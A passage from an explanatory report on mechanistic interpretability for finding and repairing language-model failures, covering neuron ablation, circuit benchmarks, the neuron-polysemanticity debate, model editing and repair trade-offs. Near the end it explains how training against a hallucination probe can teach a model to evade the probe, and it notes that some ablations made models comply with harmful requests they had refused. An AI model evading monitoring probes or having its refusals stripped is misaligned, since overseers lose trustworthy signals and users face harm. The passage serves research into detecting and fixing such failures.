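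Researchers can sometimes at least find out when a component matters. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) does this for arithmetic and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests). Its program, MechaRule, ablates neurons in groups and splits a group only if it could still contain an influential neuron. If one neuron in 1,024 matters, repeated halving finds it in about 20 ablations. In comparisons with ablating every neuron separately, MechaRule found 97% of the most influential neurons with about 2% of the computation, although it can miss a neuron if others in its group hide its effect.

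MechaRule then looks for a rule, such as "the first number is divisible by 3", that predicts on which inputs the ablation changes the outcome. It found 1,749 influential neurons across six combinations of model and task, but only 399 of them (23%) had a rule whose predictions on held-out cases had a correlation of at least 0.70 with the ablation's actual effects. Even a perfect rule would only describe when a neuron affects the outcome, without explaining the computation behind the effect.

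Sovrano and colleagues build on work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic largely with neurons that each respond to simple patterns, such as a number ending in 0, and raise the probability of certain answers. If that is right, a model can get a sum wrong without any neuron being faulty, because the neurons that respond to the sum may not raise the probability of the right answer enough.

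### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is a set of components together with the connections between them. It comes closer to a mechanism than a list does, because it includes the routes by which information travels. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits. It replaces the activations outside the circuit with those from a second, altered prompt, and measures how much of the model's behaviour survives:

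f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the margin by which the model prefers the original prompt's answer over the altered prompt's answer, and "empty" means that every component has been replaced. If the margin is 5 in the whole model, 1 with every component replaced and 4 with only the circuit intact, f is 0.75.

A larger circuit usually scores higher, so the benchmark calculates f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. CPR is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. The two scores differ when a circuit leaves out a component that works against the right answer. The margin might then rise to 6, which makes f 1.25. That improves CPR but worsens CMD, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model. CMD is the better score for investigating failures, since a method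 can raise its CPR by leaving out the components that push the model towards wrong answers.

Mueller and colleagues found that attribution and mask optimisation located circuits best. Attribution estimates each component's effect from gradients, while mask optimisation adjusts a mask value for each component, as in Yan and colleagues' joint search. A version of attribution that uses integrated gradients did best on average. These results come mostly from tasks that the models can do, such as completing a sentence with the right name, because the benchmark's designers think a model should generally succeed at a task before anyone analyses how it does so. It is unknown whether the same methods would be best at locating the source of errors.

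The ranking can also depend on the measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes this point about explanations that score parts of the input, where two measures of faithfulness may rank the same explanations differently.

### Different circuits for the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can work the same way on prompts where it fails and prompts where it succeeds, even when the circuits extracted from the two sets of prompts share only half of their connections.

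They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, they extracted three circuits per condition, 75 in all. The extraction method, ACDC, goes through the network's connections and removes those that affect the output least.

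The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different connections. But connections found for only one frequency band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction within one band also produced different circuits. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement showed the same pattern.

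Redundancy probably explains much of this. When two routes back each other up, ACDC removes whichever seems less useful in the sample, and the other then becomes essential. A slightly different sample can reverse the choice, so the two samples can produce circuits with different connections even though the model does the same thing on both.

The tests detected a real difference when Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The circuits for the two rules differed in what they did as well as in their connections. In the Pythia models, the tests could have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points. They also could not show whether the models use different token positions, or different features within a component, for rare and common tokens.

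The scoring can hide the problem because many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections the method rejected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

A developer comparing failures with successes should therefore extract the circuit for each several times, to see how much circuits differ when the prompts are of the same kind. The developer should then run each circuit on the other kind of prompt. Connections that appear in most of the extractions are the safest to report.

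A high average can also hide the cases that matter most. If f is 1 on 95 prompts and 0 on the other five, the average is 0.95, yet those five may be the model's only failures. The worry is realistic because the best-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences such as "John gave an apple to" with the right name, fails systematically on some ordinary inputs, according to work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso cited by Makou and colleagues. Reporting f separately for failures and successes would show whether an explanation covers the failures.

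### Two accounts that fit the same interventions

Two different mechanisms can predict the same result for every intervention a researcher has tried. Suppose neurons A and B are active on failing prompts and inactive on successful ones. In a chain, A activates B, and B causes the failure. In a joint mechanism, neither neuron affects the other, and the model fails only when both are active.

| Intervention | Chain | Joint mechanism |
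|---|---|---|
| Switch off A on a failing prompt | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Switch off B on a failing prompt | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Switch off both on a failing prompt | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Switch on both on a successful prompt | Fails | Fails |
| Switch on only A on a successful prompt | Fails | Succeeds |

The first four experiments show that both neurons matter but can't distinguish between the mechanisms. The fifth experiment can, and so can checking whether B stays active after A is switched off. If the mechanism is a chain, a repair to A might not last, because anything else that activates B will also cause the failure.

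More experiments may not narrow the possible explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues (2025, also described by Makou and colleagues) listed every candidate explanation of some toy networks and found that several different circuits and interpretations all met the field's current criteria. A language model has far more possible explanations, too many for anyone to list.

### Are neurons the right parts to screen?

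Researchers disagree about whether single neurons are sensible units for such an analysis. The usual view is that a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as representing more features than the activations have dimensions, so that some neurons must help represent more than one feature. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and only 5,203 explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity.

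Results like this led many researchers to study SAE latents instead, following *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). But according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams decomposed the same model and got different results, and latents that seemed to have clear meanings turned out to be vague. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* takes another approach, training networks in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections.

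On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire published an essay against the usual view, which he had helped to establish. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons have one main job and that researchers had misread the evidence. His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it responds to the V shape they have in common. Other neurons begin to detect additional, related patterns during training. One that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" unless one knows about the intermediate step.

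A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his new estimate for GPT-2 XL, in which about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons were judged to have one main meaning. The 2023 figure of 1.7% counted neurons whose level of activity could be predicted from a short explanation. This change of standard could explain much of the rise. Sampling error can't explain it, because it is only about 4 percentage points. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, also notes that the two kinds of figure are not comparable, though he considers the work important.

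Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was less impressed. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and objected that it defines a single meaning too loosely. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. The essay describes itself as a working hypothesis, and the technical paper has not yet been published.

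The dispute matters for screening because a neuron that responds to several kinds of input is harder to find. Suppose the model fails on 40% of 1,000 long prompts and on 5% of 9,000 others. If a neuron is active only on the long prompts, the model fails 40% of the time when the neuron is active, eight times the rate when it is inactive. If the neuron is also active on 2,000 of the other prompts, 1,000 in French and 1,000 about code, the failure rate when it is active drops to 16.7%, only 3.3 times the rate when it is inactive. Switching it off would also disturb those 2,000 prompts, which are unrelated to the failure.

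If Cammarata is right, developers can screen neurons directly, without an autoencoder and its reconstruction errors, and can tell what many of the candidates respond to. In MIB, SAE latents were no better than neurons at isolating the variables a model uses in a task, which gives some independent support for working with neurons. However, the best method in MIB learned directions in the activations from labelled examples and interventions, rather than using neurons or SAE latents.

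Even if neurons were easy to interpret, researchers would still need causal tests. Nanda warns that knowing what single neurons respond to doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because two neurons with clear meanings can have a joint effect that neither has alone.

### Does the location show where to edit?

Editing methods such as ROME, published in 2022, are based on the idea that the best place to repair a failure is the component that stores the information behind it. They identify layers that seem to hold a fact, such as the city where a building stands, and change the weights there.

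In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model helps to edit it. They located facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the name of the fact's subject so that the model loses the fact, then restores the original activations at one place at a time and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. They then edited various layers to replace the fact with a new one. The recovery measured at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work. Tracing was somewhat informative in one variant of the task, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise, but even then the choice of layer predicted success far better.

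Tracing shows where information passes on its way to the answer. An edit only has to override that information at some point along the way, and it can do so at many layers.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch optimised their edits for each location and found that edits at random locations could work as well as training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour originates where the edit was made, unless edits elsewhere work less well.

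But locating components can sometimes help with repair. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares ways of choosing which parts of a model to train in order to remove or change facts. Training the parts that look facts up, identified by what they compute, produced edits that held up better when the question changed form and were harder to reverse by further training. These edits also had fewer side effects than edits to components chosen only for their causal effect on the output.

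### Suppressing, correcting and retraining

Repairs differ in how much of the cause they leave in place. For the neuron that diverts an attention head on long prompts, a developer has three main options:

| Repair | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the behaviour | Set the neuron to zero whenever the model runs | The fault remains and may act through other components |
| Correct the cause | Change the head's weights so that it keeps attending to the instruction | The same weights may serve other tasks |
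| Retrain | Fine-tune the model on long documents with good answers | The model may learn something narrower than intended |

Retraining may correct the cause of a failure or only teach the model to suppress the result, and we can't tell which from the failure rate on familiar prompts. For example, OpenAI was suppressing the result when it told the model not to mention goblins, and trying to correct the cause when it removed the reward.

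The results from Sovrano and colleagues show why counting corrected errors is not enough. Ablating the influential neurons corrected up to 72.8% of the eligible wrong answers in arithmetic, but ablations also made at least 97.6% of the eligible right answers wrong. If one ablation did both in a model that gets 900 of 1,000 sums right, it would correct about 73 answers and make about 878 wrong. Some ablations also made models comply with harmful requests they had previously refused. The researchers present the method as a way to explain behaviour and don't edit any weights.

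A component that detects a failure can also guide retraining. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast episode with two of Goodfire's researchers, describes how the company used a hallucination probe as a training signal. Training against a probe can teach the model to evade it. If the probe reads one direction in the activations, training can move the same information to another direction, and the model then scores better but hallucinates as much as before. Goodfire therefore ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. Training can change the copy's activations only by changing the text it is given, so writing fewer false statements should be the easier way to improve the score. The model could still learn to phrase false statements in ways the probe misses, so the final test has to check facts another way.

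### What a repair can damage

Before adopting a repair, a developer should measure at least the following on held-out data:

- the failure itself, including on reworded prompts and in other languages
- right answers that the repair spoils, counted separately from the errors it corrects
- the opposite failure, such as refusing harmless requests after a repair against harmful ones
- related facts and unrelated abilities
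- whether the failure returns after further fine-tuning

A benchmark of 500 questions is too small to rule out a fall in accuracy from 90% to 89%. Detecting that fall reliably takes about 14,700 independent answers from each version of the model.

The repair also has to compete with simpler remedies. Suppose a developer steers a model away from false answers and compares this with a rule that replaces its least certain answers with "I don't know":

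| Out of 1,000 questions | Original model | With steering | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 480 | 520 |
| False | 300 | 150 | 110 |
| "I don't know" | 100 | 370 | 370 |

Steering halves the number of false answers but loses 120 right ones, or 0.8 for each false answer it prevents. That loss may be acceptable in medicine but not in a quiz. But the rule prevents more false answers, loses fewer right ones and needs no access to the model's components, so the developer should choose it even if the steering experiment located a real cause.
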